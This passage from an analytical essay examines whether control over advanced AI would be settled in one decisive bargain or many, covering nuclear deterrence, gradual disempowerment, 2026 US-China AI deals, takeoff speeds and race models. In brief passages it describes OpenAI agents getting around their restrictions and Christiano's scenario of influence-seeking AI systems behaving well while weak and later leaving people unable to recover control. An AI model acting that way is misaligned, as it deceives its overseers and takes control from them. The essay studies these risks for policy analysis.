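| Dominance doctrine, as described by Amadori and colleagues | 1 to 4 | A winner, which may then stop other AI programmes by threats or force |
| Aschenbrenner | All five | A winner and a settlement on its terms, with a danger of attack beforehand |
| Katzke and Futerman | 5, with 3 and 4 at least as shared beliefs | A confrontation before anyone wins, unless states agree to hold back |
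| Patell and Guest | 5, with 3 and 4 only as fears | A risk of confrontation, whether or not anyone could win |

### Could a lead in AI disarm a nuclear power?

A state far ahead in AI still could not dictate terms to a country able to destroy its cities in return. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace argued this against premise 3 in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, recorded in November 2025. Deterrence depends on a *second-strike capability*, the ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating nuclear strike. To remove a rival's capability, the leading state would have to destroy all of the rival's nuclear weapons at once, cut the links between its leaders and their weapons, or build defences strong enough to stop its missiles.

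Submarines make the first of these very difficult. Radar hardly works through seawater, the search covers tens of millions of square miles, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker that missed even one submarine could not expect a meaningful victory. AI might do better against missile launchers on trucks, because the United States probably already has more satellite and other data than its analysts can process. But the defender can respond cheaply with netting over roads and decoy vehicles.

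An attacker also cannot rehearse a first strike against the real target, so Winter-Levy and Lalwani regard even a 95% effective strike as a huge gamble. If 95% is the share of warheads destroyed, 20 would remain from an arsenal of 400. If it is the chance of destroying them all, the attacker would face a one-in-twenty chance of retaliation and would have to trust an estimate that nobody had been able to test. Lalwani asks whether a president who was told that an AI system had located every Chinese nuclear weapon would believe it firmly enough to attack.

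Economic power alone would not give one side control over its rivals. Aschenbrenner suggests that growth could reach tens of percent a year and leave rivals far behind within a decade. An economy that grew by 30% a year for ten years would end up about 14 times as large as one that started at the same size and did not grow. By Winter-Levy's figures, the American economy is already about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States cannot force Russia to give way on anything Russia considers vital. In the discussion under KatjaGrace's post, Christiano thought others were more likely to seize a dominant company's assets by force than the company was to seize theirs.

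The strongest reply to the nuclear objection is that an attacker might not have to find the weapons. Winter-Levy and Lalwani themselves think a cyber attack may be the most plausible way to prevent retaliation. Missiles cannot reach a command bunker 700 metres underground, but hackers might get into the networks that carry its orders. If those networks failed, submarine crews might never receive the order to fire, unless they had standing orders. However, malware is also hard to test on the real target, and states can make the attack harder. Global Security Review's *The AI Revolution's Outsized Impact on Deterrence* recommends doing so by physically isolating American command systems.

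A leader might also get its way without a strike, by making a rival doubt that its own weapons would work. The rival can't test its deterrent against an unknown form of attack, just as the leader can't rehearse the attack. But the most plausible weapon, a hidden way into the rival's command network, is poorly suited to making threats. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* distinguishes between capabilities that an actor can reveal and still use, such as nuclear weapons, and those that work only while they are secret. A hidden way into a network belongs to the second group, because proving that it exists would help the rival close it. A missile shield would work much better as a threat, but building one would take a huge and visible effort, which would give rivals time to respond.

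Winter-Levy says that contests between nuclear powers depend less on which side is stronger than on a "balance of nerves", meaning which side will run the greater risk of escalation. A country defending its territory or government will usually risk more than one trying to extend its influence, so even a believable threat might win the leader concessions on trade or technology but not a surrender.

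Very fast progress would weaken these objections. Winter-Levy accepts that AI might invent methods nobody can foresee, and that a state could become vulnerable if AI improved faster than it could adapt. He still expects physical limits to hold and armed forces to take much longer to test and adopt a breakthrough than AI takes to produce it.

The nuclear objection weakens the claim that a leader could dictate terms more than it weakens the claim that rivals would act first. A 5% chance of retaliation may deter a leader from attacking, but a rival that learns it has only a 5% chance of being able to retaliate will not feel safe. It may attack first to stop the leader from gaining an advantage, even though the leader would never have dared to use it.

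## Why might control be settled in many steps, or without any bargain?

If even a large lead in AI does not let its holder dictate terms, control may be settled in some way other than a single confrontation. Writers who expect this predict quite different things, though people often group them together as expecting "gradual" change. Some expect many actors to strike many bargains and correct the bad ones. Others expect people to lose control without bargaining over it. A few expect smooth progress in which one step still matters far more than the rest, which leaves room for a decisive bargaining moment.

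### Many bargains, with time to correct them

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated AI growth in a 2008 exchange, published in 2013 as the book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Yudkowsky thought one AI system might improve itself so fast that it left the rest of the world behind. Hanson argued that growth would be widely shared, because innovation mostly consists of many small improvements, which firms copy, buy and sell. Suppose twenty developers each find improvements worth 1% a month and trade them all. Each then advances by about 22% a month, while a developer that doesn't trade advances by 1%.

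A developer might do better by taking everyone else's ideas and keeping its own ideas secret. In this example, that would put it only about 13% ahead after a year. But a developer that made half of all the improvements and kept them secret would be more than three times as far along as the others. Hanson's conclusion therefore holds only if no single developer makes a large share of the discoveries.

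Control might be settled in many steps even if progress is fast. In *Economics of the Singularity* (2008), Robin Hanson suggested that the world economy, which then doubled about every 15 years, might come to double every month or even every week. He expected many parties to share in that growth because each would still need to trade with the others.

Christiano argued for gradual change on different grounds in *Takeoff Speeds* (2018). Before anyone builds an AI system that can transform the world, a slightly worse one will probably already be in use. The first very powerful system would then face rivals that were almost as capable. Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, far faster than the world economy has ever grown, so even his "slow" takeoff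 would put a lot of pressure on institutions.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect much slower change. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity. Factory owners who simply swapped a steam engine for an electric motor gained little, and the large gains came about forty years later, after owners had redesigned their buildings and ways of working. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy over decades for similar reasons. They also distinguish a system's abilities from its power. A hospital decides whether an AI system may prescribe drugs, and a bank decides whether it may move money. Each decision involves a small bargain over price, access and liability, and the hospital or bank can reverse it after a bad failure.

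Many companies may be handing over decisions to AI before they know how to take them back. In a 2026 Deloitte survey that covered only companies already using AI, almost a quarter made at least moderate use of AI agents, systems that can act on their own, but only one in five had a mature way of governing those agents. The argument from slow adoption also applies less well to AI research, because a developer that wants its own systems to do its research doesn't have to wait for hospitals or banks to adopt AI.

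Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues in *My Response to AI 2027* (2025) that even very fast AI progress need not produce a single winner. He is replying to a scenario in which a superintelligent system kills nearly everyone with biological weapons by about 2030. Buterin objects that the scenario gives the attacker much more advanced technology but leaves everyone else with roughly what they have now. If the strongest AI can cover the countryside in factories within a few years, he says, the second strongest should be able to put air filters and virus sensors in buildings. He wants capable AI to be widely available so that defenders can keep up.

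This works only if the defenders' systems are nearly as good as the attacker's and the defenders have time to use them. An attacker needs to find only one weakness, whereas defenders may have to refit millions of buildings. Better defences against disease would also do little to stop someone taking control of a government.

### Preparing for a long contest

Countries racing to build advanced AI may gain its advantages in stages rather than all at once. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a paper for the research organisation RAND, describes five races between countries: to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), to use AI throughout their economies, to dominate the world market for it, to gain military and intelligence power from it, and to avoid a disastrous race to the bottom on safety. AGI is roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work. A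 country could lead in one race and trail in another, and some researchers doubt that any of them has a recognisable finish line.

Jackson thinks a country that reaches advanced AI later could still gain more overall by managing the risks better. He expects the first country's benefits, and its losses from accidents and misuse, to be spread over many years. Suppose the first country gains 100 a year but loses 60 to accidents and misuse. A second country starts three years later, gains 90 a year and loses 30. Nine years after the first country started, their total net gains would be equal, and the second country's would be larger after that if the same rates continued.

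This outcome depends on the leader leaving its rival alone for those nine years. If the leader could use its early lead to cut off the rival's chips or disable its data centres, the rival's better safety record would not matter. Jackson mainly considers futures between radical abundance and human extinction, and his argument applies much less to a lead that is decisive from the start.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, another RAND paper, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a strategy meant to avoid depending on any one course. They think it is dangerous to believe that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage, because that belief encourages an all-out race. Under their strategy, the United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, without trying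 to win the race or slow it down. The aim is for the country to be able to survive bad surprises and keep its options open.

Resilience of this kind could make an encounter less final. In the earlier calculation, an 80% chance of escaping punishment lowered the largest prize a party would pass up from 19 to 3.8. If the victim's resilience cut that chance to 40%, the figure would rise to 11.4. But a rival may be unable to tell whether new ways of countering its weapons are meant for defence or for an attack.

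### Losing control without a bargain

People could also lose control without anyone trying to take it from them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well today. People control them deliberately, through votes, laws and choices about what to buy, and people also have influence because these systems need them. Firms need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas spread only if people repeat them. AI could weaken this second kind of influence by doing what people now do.

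The process might begin in the economy, as firms replace workers with cheaper or better AI systems and wages fall as a share of all income. People's spending would then have less effect on what the economy produces, and more of its output would go to the systems' owners or into the chips and electricity the systems use.

Governments come to depend less on their citizens too. A government that gets half its revenue from taxes on wages has to take a general strike seriously, but one that gets a twentieth from wages and most of the rest from AI companies can wait the strike out. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, but an automated army might not refuse. Cultural ideas can also spread widely without much human help as AI systems write more of what people read and become people's companions and advisers.

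These changes would reinforce each other. Companies that had grown rich from automation could lobby for laws that favoured more of it, governments that depended on their taxes would have reason to agree, and AI-written media could make all this seem normal. People might still vote but be less and less able to make a government act on the result. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in a permanent loss of human influence, even if no AI system ever set out to gain power.

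If control passes to AI in many small steps, it is hard to say when anyone could refuse. Suppose a company can save 5% of its costs by letting an AI system do all its purchasing. Its managers can say no, but their competitors will probably adopt such systems, and the company will then lose business without preserving human control anywhere else. The managers also have little reason to think their decision is important, because one purchasing department makes no difference to who runs society. A government could refuse on everyone's behalf, but it might fear falling behind other countries.

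In gradual disempowerment, there is also nobody to bargain with. A state that loses its land piece by piece in Fearon's model faces an opponent who demands each piece, but people can lose control gradually without anyone demanding it or breaking an agreement. Reputation can't restrain anyone in that case, however much they value future dealings, because there is no broken agreement to remember or punish.

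People might keep their influence even if they lost their wages. They could own shares in AI companies, or elect governments that taxed those companies and divided the money. If AI systems reliably did what their users wanted, people could also ask them to help stop the process. Slow problems also leave time for a response, as when many countries cut air pollution. Unlike air pollution, though, gradual disempowerment might make voters less able to pass laws against it. The size of that effect is still a guess, because Kulveit and colleagues offer a plausible chain of causes but no measurement.

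In military command, people could lose control to AI without any bargain while formally staying in charge. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI), Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, discusses the need to define which decisions humans must make. He thinks that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. An officer might still approve every strike but have no time to question the recommendation.

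Kulveit and colleagues describe a process that might never give people a definite question to answer, and so no clear moment to refuse. A legislature could create that moment by voting on whether to ban superintelligence. In November 2026, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned against a "handover" of society to AI and called on researchers to leave the "default path". Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, responded by calling for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

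### Smooth progress with one decisive step

Progress is continuous if capabilities improve without sudden jumps, but their consequences can still change suddenly. If a shareholder buys 1% of a company every month, the purchase that takes the holding past 50% matters far more than the one before it.

Something similar could happen with weapons. Suppose one state is building a missile shield and its rival can fire 400 warheads. The first version lets through 10% of them, and each new version lets through a tenth as many as the last. About 40 warheads get past the first version and about four get past the second. The chance that the shield stops all 400 is only 2% with the second version but 67% with the third, assuming that each warhead gets through or fails independently. Each new version makes the same proportional improvement, but only the third gives the state a good chance of escaping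 retaliation. The rival would therefore have much more reason to bargain or attack just before the third version than just before the second.

If each version after the second only halved the share of warheads that got through, the chance of stopping them all would rise from 2% to 13%, then 37%, 61% and 78%. The rival would have several opportunities to object, and no single one would matter as much.

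In *Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to Decisive Strategic Advantage* (2019), Kokotajlo argues that a developer could gain a decisive advantage without a sudden breakthrough, even in a takeoff that lasts years, because the same lead in time becomes a larger lead in technology as progress speeds up.

Christiano expects AI progress to be gradual, but one scenario in his *What Failure Looks Like* (2019) ends abruptly. AI systems that seek influence behave well while they are weak, and people slowly come to depend on them. Then a war, a cyber attack or a natural disaster causes some of them to fail, and the failures spread until people can no longer recover control. That event would settle who has control without a bargain, because neither side would need to make an offer or a threat.

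Many rounds of bargaining don't rule out a decisive one. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race between the United States and China as a series of strategic interactions. A series can consist of equally important rounds, or of minor rounds followed by one that settles nearly everything.

### What the deals of 2026 bound anyone to

Governments and AI companies made several deals in the second half of 2026, and so far these look more like many small bargains than one large one. On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the United States and China alert each other to AI incidents (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). China's Commerce Ministry then confirmed that the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI during that month's trade talks (Global Times, *China, US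 hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

The White House announced the results on 25 September, after Trump and Xi met in Washington. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts. The two countries would hold a regular dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November, and open a channel for reporting AI incidents. The texts differ even on the name of the technology, which is "super intelligence" in the American text and AI in the Chinese one.

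These terms committed the two governments to talk, but didn't require either to build less or reveal more. Either could back out by missing a meeting or not answering a message. One investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether the agreement defined an "incident", and who would be at each end of the channel. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, called for the November meeting to discuss which events each side must report, how quickly, and what should happen if a side fails to report. Those rules would make it easier to tell when a side had broken its promise.

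The November dialogue had not taken place by 24 November. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, reported that both governments had confirmed it for 27 November. On the 24th, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) described it as due that month.

Trump and Xi met separately in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But VOA found no mention of this in any written statement from the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how it would work or be monitored. Either side could reinterpret the understanding without contradicting any published text.

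Meanwhile, the two countries were in a much harder dispute over chips, which affects how much computing power each has. Bessent had kept export controls out of his September proposal. Washington tightened them shortly before the Shenzhen meeting and Beijing threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. China had suspended its own ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but only until late November.

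Both sides could therefore retaliate within weeks, and neither had to wait long for another meeting. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that Trump and Xi had already met in May and September, expected to meet again in December, and had extended their trade truce only to 10 January 2027. Short terms like these resemble Schelling's instalments, since a side that does badly in one round doesn't have to live with the result for long. They also mean neither side has given up much permanently.

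In the United States, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Each company would have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026). NDTV Profit quoted Trump as calling the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. A company that ignored it would risk bad publicity and perhaps the president's anger. An auditor could expose a breach if free to publish its findings.

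The companies also restrained themselves. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some of its training in August, and a hold on its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September, after further incidents in which its AI agents got around their restrictions, OpenAI paused most other work in which its most capable models could use tools. It said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press. OpenAI would judge for itself when that was, so it could end the pause on its own. It still lost time, though, and a competitor that kept working would keep the time it gained.

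A company can easily withdraw a promise to pause development. Anthropic once pledged to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped the pledge in February 2026. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). That makes restraint least likely in a close race, when it would put a company at the greatest disadvantage.

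In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) and committed the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it. Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to match that commitment. An offer to match differs from a promise to act alone because each company can respond to what the other does. If Anthropic sent its evaluators away, OpenAI could do the same the next day. The arrangement is therefore easy to reverse, but Anthropic also has a reason to keep its side. The offer covered only evaluators, and neither company gave the other a say over when to build a more powerful system.

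### Small deals before a large one

Someone who expects a decisive bargaining moment can accept all this and reply that small deals would also come before such a moment. The great powers of Europe settled two crises over Morocco before the First World War, and in 1912 and 1913 they held a conference in London to contain the Balkan wars. An observer in 1913 could have pointed to a good record of settling disputes as they arose, but the next crisis, in July 1914, led to war.

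The deals of 2026 are therefore weak evidence about which view is right. Suppose someone thinks a decisive moment is as likely as not. Suppose they also think deals like these had a 90% chance of happening if control will be settled in many small steps, and an 80% chance if a decisive moment is coming. After seeing the deals, they should lower their estimate of a decisive moment only from 50% to about 47%.

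None of the deals of 2026 tested whether the United States and China could keep correcting bargains over the things that matter most. More ambitious deals would be better evidence. For example, the two countries might agree on how much computing power each could have, then renegotiate peacefully when one of them pulled ahead.

Small deals might also prepare officials for a large one. After using an incident channel for years, they would know whom to call in a crisis and might have learned when to believe each other. But The Straits Times quoted Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution as saying that a grand bargain or an AI arms control treaty was very unlikely for the foreseeable future. He also thought Trump felt free to approve the talks because he was confident the United States was ahead. If so, the talks could become harder to continue as China caught up, when both sides would have more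 to bargain over.

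## How does the speed of AI progress change the number of chances to bargain?

The number of chances to bargain is roughly the length of the transition to superhuman AI divided by the time one round of bargaining takes. In a round, one side makes an offer, both sides verify what they need to, and the other side responds. If a round takes six months, a five-year transition allows ten rounds, while a six-month transition allows only one.

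Six months is quick for arms control. The first US–Soviet talks on limiting strategic weapons took two and a half years, from November 1969 to May 1972, and a five-year transition would have room for only two negotiations of that length. Trump and Xi met every few months in 2026, but they agreed to no terms on AI that inspectors would have to check.

Forecasts of the transition's length vary. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes an older model by the researcher Tom Davidson. He expected AI to go from being able to do 20% of all jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and to become significantly superhuman within another year. Four years would allow eight six-month rounds of bargaining.

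The philosopher William MacAskill of Forethought expects AI progress to speed up in the last part of the transition. In the exchange around *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his best guess is that once AI does all AI research, one year will bring three to five years of progress at current rates. He gives perhaps a 10–20% chance to a much larger jump. Under his best guess, that year would have room for two six-month rounds of bargaining, but during each round the systems under discussion would advance as much as they now do in 18 to 30 months, so an offer could be out of date before the other side answered it.

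### What shorter rounds would change

Shorter rounds help agreements hold because a cheat has less time before the other side responds. Suppose a state that secretly breaks an agreement gains 2 points a month until its rival finds out at the end of the round, then loses 1 point a month until the transition is over. This example ignores anything that happens after the transition. With six-month rounds, a state that cheats at the start of a five-year transition gains 12 points and loses 54. In a six-month transition, it still gains 12 but loses nothing. If rounds in that six-month transition took one month instead, it would gain 2 and lose 5, so it would do better to keep its word.

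In this example, a side gains by cheating once fewer than three rounds remain. That period covers the last 18 months if each round takes six months, but only the last three months if each takes one. A rival that foresees the cheating may stop cooperating earlier, as in a game with a known last round. However, neither side is likely to know exactly when the transition will end.

AI negotiators could shorten a round of bargaining by drafting and comparing thousands of possible agreements overnight, but drafting may be a small part of the work. If a six-month round includes one month of drafting, three months of inspecting data centres and two months of getting political approval, it would still take five months with instant drafting. To fit ten rounds into a six-month transition, each would have to take about 18 days.

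Governments could save time by preparing for negotiations. Washington and Moscow set up a direct link in 1963, after messages had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. Monitoring equipment already running in data centres would save more time than faster messages. Governments could also let AI systems approve deals, but leaders would then have to honour terms they barely had time to read. Faster negotiators could also speed up a commitment race until nobody had time to step in.

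The length of the transition is also partly a choice. According to the legal news site Lawfare, *AI 2040*, by Kokotajlo and co-authors, proposes ways to delay superintelligence and imagines the United States and China becoming extremely open about their AI research. Delay would leave time for more rounds of bargaining, and openness would make verification faster in each round.

### What a lead is worth

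The speed of progress also affects how far ahead a given lead puts its holder. If capability doubles at a steady rate, the leader is ahead by a factor of

2^(lead ÷ doubling time).

With a three-month lead, the leader has about 1.7 times its rival's capability if capability doubles every four months, and 64 times if it doubles every half month. If the doubling time were four months today and progress became three to five times as fast, as in MacAskill's best guess, the same lead would give the leader about 5 to 13 times its rival's capability.

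Power does not necessarily grow in proportion to AI capability. Researchers often measure capability by the difficulty or length of the tasks a system can complete, but a system that can handle programming tasks 64 times as long does not give its owner 64 times as many missiles, chips or allies. Sometimes a modest improvement matters more than a huge one. A system slightly better at finding software flaws might get into an enemy's command network, while a vastly better theorem prover might have no military use for years.

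The calculation also assumes that the lead stays at three months while AI progress speeds up. Kokotajlo once based an argument on a similar assumption and later found it was wrong.

### Kokotajlo's argument and its flaw

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) started from Christiano's prediction that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo thought there was at least a 30% chance that a single AI project, or a single AI, would be able to get far enough ahead to dominate the rest. Many people had taken Christiano's prediction to mean that nobody would get that far ahead.

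He began with military history, arguing that at several points in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. For example, iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and later ships made the steamships obsolete. He guessed that Germany in 1939 would have beaten the entire world of 1910 about nine times out of ten. If a 30-year lead was enough then, a 3-year lead should be enough when progress is 10 times as fast, and a 0.3-year lead when it is 100 times as fast.

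The history is debatable. A German army sent back to 1910 might have run out of fuel, because the oil industry of the time could not have supplied it. American forces in Afghanistan had far more modern weapons than the Taliban, but the Taliban still took back the country.

Kokotajlo argued that one project could get so far ahead by hoarding its discoveries, even without making more of them than everyone else combined. If every project can use what the others publish, the one with the most secrets knows the most. He expected spying and leaks to increase only a little, even if technology advanced 10 to 100 times as fast, because the same kinds of people and institutions would be involved. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to build a bomb. A project that sold nothing would also need money, but AI companies were already running for years without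 a profit.

England tried to hoard its early industrial technology, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled it out. Kokotajlo replied that a whole economy leaks much more than one AI project would. He also doubted that rivals could easily pool their research against the leader, because he thought progress in AI depended on rare, talented people talking face to face.

He imagined the leading companies "going quiet" early in the transition, with the front-runner a year ahead. Leaks might cut its lead to six months, which he equated with 15 to 150 years in the industrial era. But if progress is 10 to 100 times faster than it was then, six months is equivalent to only 5 to 50 years, and much of that range is below the 30 years he needed.

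The bigger mistake, he explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, was to confuse a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If everyone innovates ten times as fast, a project needs ten times as many secret ideas to stay three years ahead.

Suppose a project has 300 secret ideas and the rest of the world publishes 100 a year. A rival that relies on published ideas is three years behind. Over the next five years, publication grows exponentially to 1,000 ideas a year, which adds about 1,950 public ideas. Both projects can use these, and the leader keeps adding secrets.

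| Share of its new ideas the leader finds itself | Lead after five years, in ideas | Lead after five years, in time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | About 520 | 6 months |
| 30% | About 1,140 | 14 months |
| 50% | About 2,250 | 27 months |

In every row, the leader has more secrets than it started with but is less than three years ahead. To keep its three-year lead, it would have to find about 58% of its new ideas itself, more than the rest of the world publishes. This is very close to the objection Kokotajlo set out to answer.

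If neither project shares anything and the rival makes the same discoveries three years later, the rival stays three years behind, and the gap in ideas grows as both speed up. So faster progress shrinks a lead in time when the progress comes mostly from shared ideas, but not when it comes from research each project keeps to itself.

Kokotajlo concluded that a widely shared takeoff has a strong built-in tendency to prevent a decisive advantage, but he still thought a slow takeoff could produce one. He thought it would probably be enough for one company to do about 30% of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. That share is too small to preserve a three-year lead in the example above, but it could rise as the company's own systems took over its research. He also still thought a decisive advantage was more likely with AI than in the past, because spying would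 not speed up as much as technology.

He left open whether a lead in time or a lead in inventions matters more. His correction is reassuring if power depends on how long a rival needs to catch up. It is less reassuring if power depends on having particular inventions that the rival lacks, because the number of those inventions can keep growing while the leader's lead in time shrinks.

### How close the leaders are today

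AI models have recently held the lead only briefly. The research organisation Epoch AI combines more than 50 benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Seventeen models led between then and June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks each, and none lasted more than 98 days. *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, an article in The Decoder, notes that the jumps between leaders have also become smaller.

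However, the seven-week figure understates how long a rival company takes to catch up, because Epoch counts each model's lead separately even when the same company made the next leading model. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days and its successor o1 for another 98, so OpenAI was ahead for more than six months straight. Epoch's scores also put OpenAI in front from April to November 2025, through four successive models.

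Some of the changes of leader may also be noise. The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, or less than two points every seven weeks. The confidence interval for a single model can be several times as wide as that, yet Epoch counts any increase, however small, as a change of leader.

Another measure compares the best closed models with the best *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. In May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI found that open models had trailed by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025. *How far behind are open models?* compares public and private benchmarks and finds that the public ones may understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But private tests often run open models through outside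 hosting companies, and poor hosting could make them look worse than they are.

A four-month lag and an 8-point gap do not quite match, because at 14 points a year, 8 points should take about seven months. This is partly because the leading score rises in jumps. Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.6 came out in April 2026 and scored 151.6. Gemini 3 Pro, a closed model, had first passed that score five months earlier. Three days after Kimi's release, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored about 8 points higher. A rival can therefore be only a few months behind the last model it matched but much further behind the newest one.

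### Why a close race may not stay close

Leads are short today partly because ideas spread easily. Researchers change jobs, companies publish some of their methods, and competitors study each other's products. If AI systems did most of the research inside each company, competitors would have fewer people to hire away and fewer published methods to learn from. Leads would then stop shrinking because less of the progress would be shared, as Kokotajlo pointed out.

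Suppose one company fully automates its AI research three months before its closest competitor. At MacAskill's rate, it makes 9 to 15 months' worth of ordinary progress in that time, while the competitor makes three. When the competitor automates its own research, it is still three months behind, but a three-month lag now amounts to three to five times as much progress as before. Bostrom's argument for a single winner depends on a similar gap in progress, but a larger one.

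Unequal access to chips could also create a gap between the leading companies. A company that quickly copies a competitor's method may still need years to build the data centres to use it. Long leads have occurred recently, since GPT-4's lasted almost a year.

None of this makes a runaway leader likely. Competitors might automate their research within days of each other, or a shortage of chips might slow the leader as much as everyone else. But short leads while people still do much of the research are weak evidence about how long leads will last once AI does it.

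### Racing or stopping

A close race and a lopsided one may call for different agreements. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, models two states that each choose once between racing to superintelligence and pausing to make it safe. A state that pauses can still reach it first, but racing improves its chances.

A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1−W to the loser, where W is the size of the winner's advantage. A state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control of its system, in which case both states lose C. The 15% is a judgement that Roussel and colleagues made after looking at surveys in which a large minority or a bare majority of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of disaster. Other values would change the results.

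Suppose two states are evenly matched and the winner gets everything, so W is 1. If both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning safely and an expected payoff of 0.5. If only one races, its chance of winning rises to about 82% at the lowest level of technological uncertainty that Roussel and colleagues plot. Its expected payoff is 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C), which is less than 0.5 if C is above about 1.6. A state whose rival is racing has more reason to race, because pausing would leave it with only an 18% chance of winning and would not remove the danger. It pauses only if C is above about 8.9.

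These thresholds, and the corresponding ones for two unevenly matched states, separate four "strategic worlds". In the last column, one state would have an 88% chance of winning if both made the same choice.

| World | What the states do | Range of C when evenly matched | Range of C when one is well ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Below 1.6 | Below 1.4 |
| Trust | Both pause if each expects the other to, and otherwise both race | 1.6 to 8.9 | None |
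| Subversion | The leader pauses and the other races | None | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Above 8.9 | Above 3.6 |

The Trust world is the assurance game that Katzke and Futerman describe. In Subversion, which is less familiar, the leader is so likely to win that it can be careful, but its caution gives the other state a chance to overtake it.

A smaller prize makes pausing easier. With W at 0.7, the thresholds for evenly matched states fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 5.9. Doubling the technological uncertainty lowers the upper threshold more, to about 2.2, because racing then improves a state's odds less. Fast progress is likely to make pausing harder by raising W, which depends partly on how quickly a winner can turn superintelligence into military power.

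Roussel and colleagues argue that states increasingly see loss of control as harmful, citing surveys, expert statements and new government safety institutes. In one poll, 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. But the thresholds depend on how a government would weigh losing control against falling behind a rival, which polls don't measure.

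They also acknowledge that a more realistic model would have a sequence of moves, because a state can reconsider as the race develops. For example, if C is 2.5, evenly matched states can both pause as long as they trust each other. But if one then pulls well ahead, perhaps because it has more chips, the other does better to start racing again. The two would need new terms to keep the pause going, and if the gap opened within a few weeks, bargaining that took six months would finish too late.

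## Would the parties know that the moment had come?

Even a fast negotiation has to start in time, so a party would have to recognise a decisive bargaining moment when it arrives. To do that, it would have to know how capable its own AI systems are, how capable its rival's are, and what level of capability would decide the contest.

A developer may not notice that its newest model can do AI research unaided, even if it has a spy in its rival's laboratory and knows that such a model would give its owner a lead that rivals couldn't close. This is because a test can show that a model has an ability much more easily than it can show that the model lacks one. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024), a mathematical model of such testing, therefore treats the results as an estimate of the least that AI systems can do.

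During the Second World War, the American government knew its own progress towards an atomic bomb and had a good idea of what a bomb would do, but it did not know how far Germany had got. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) gives this as part of the reason the government put speed before safety. Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail to build one.

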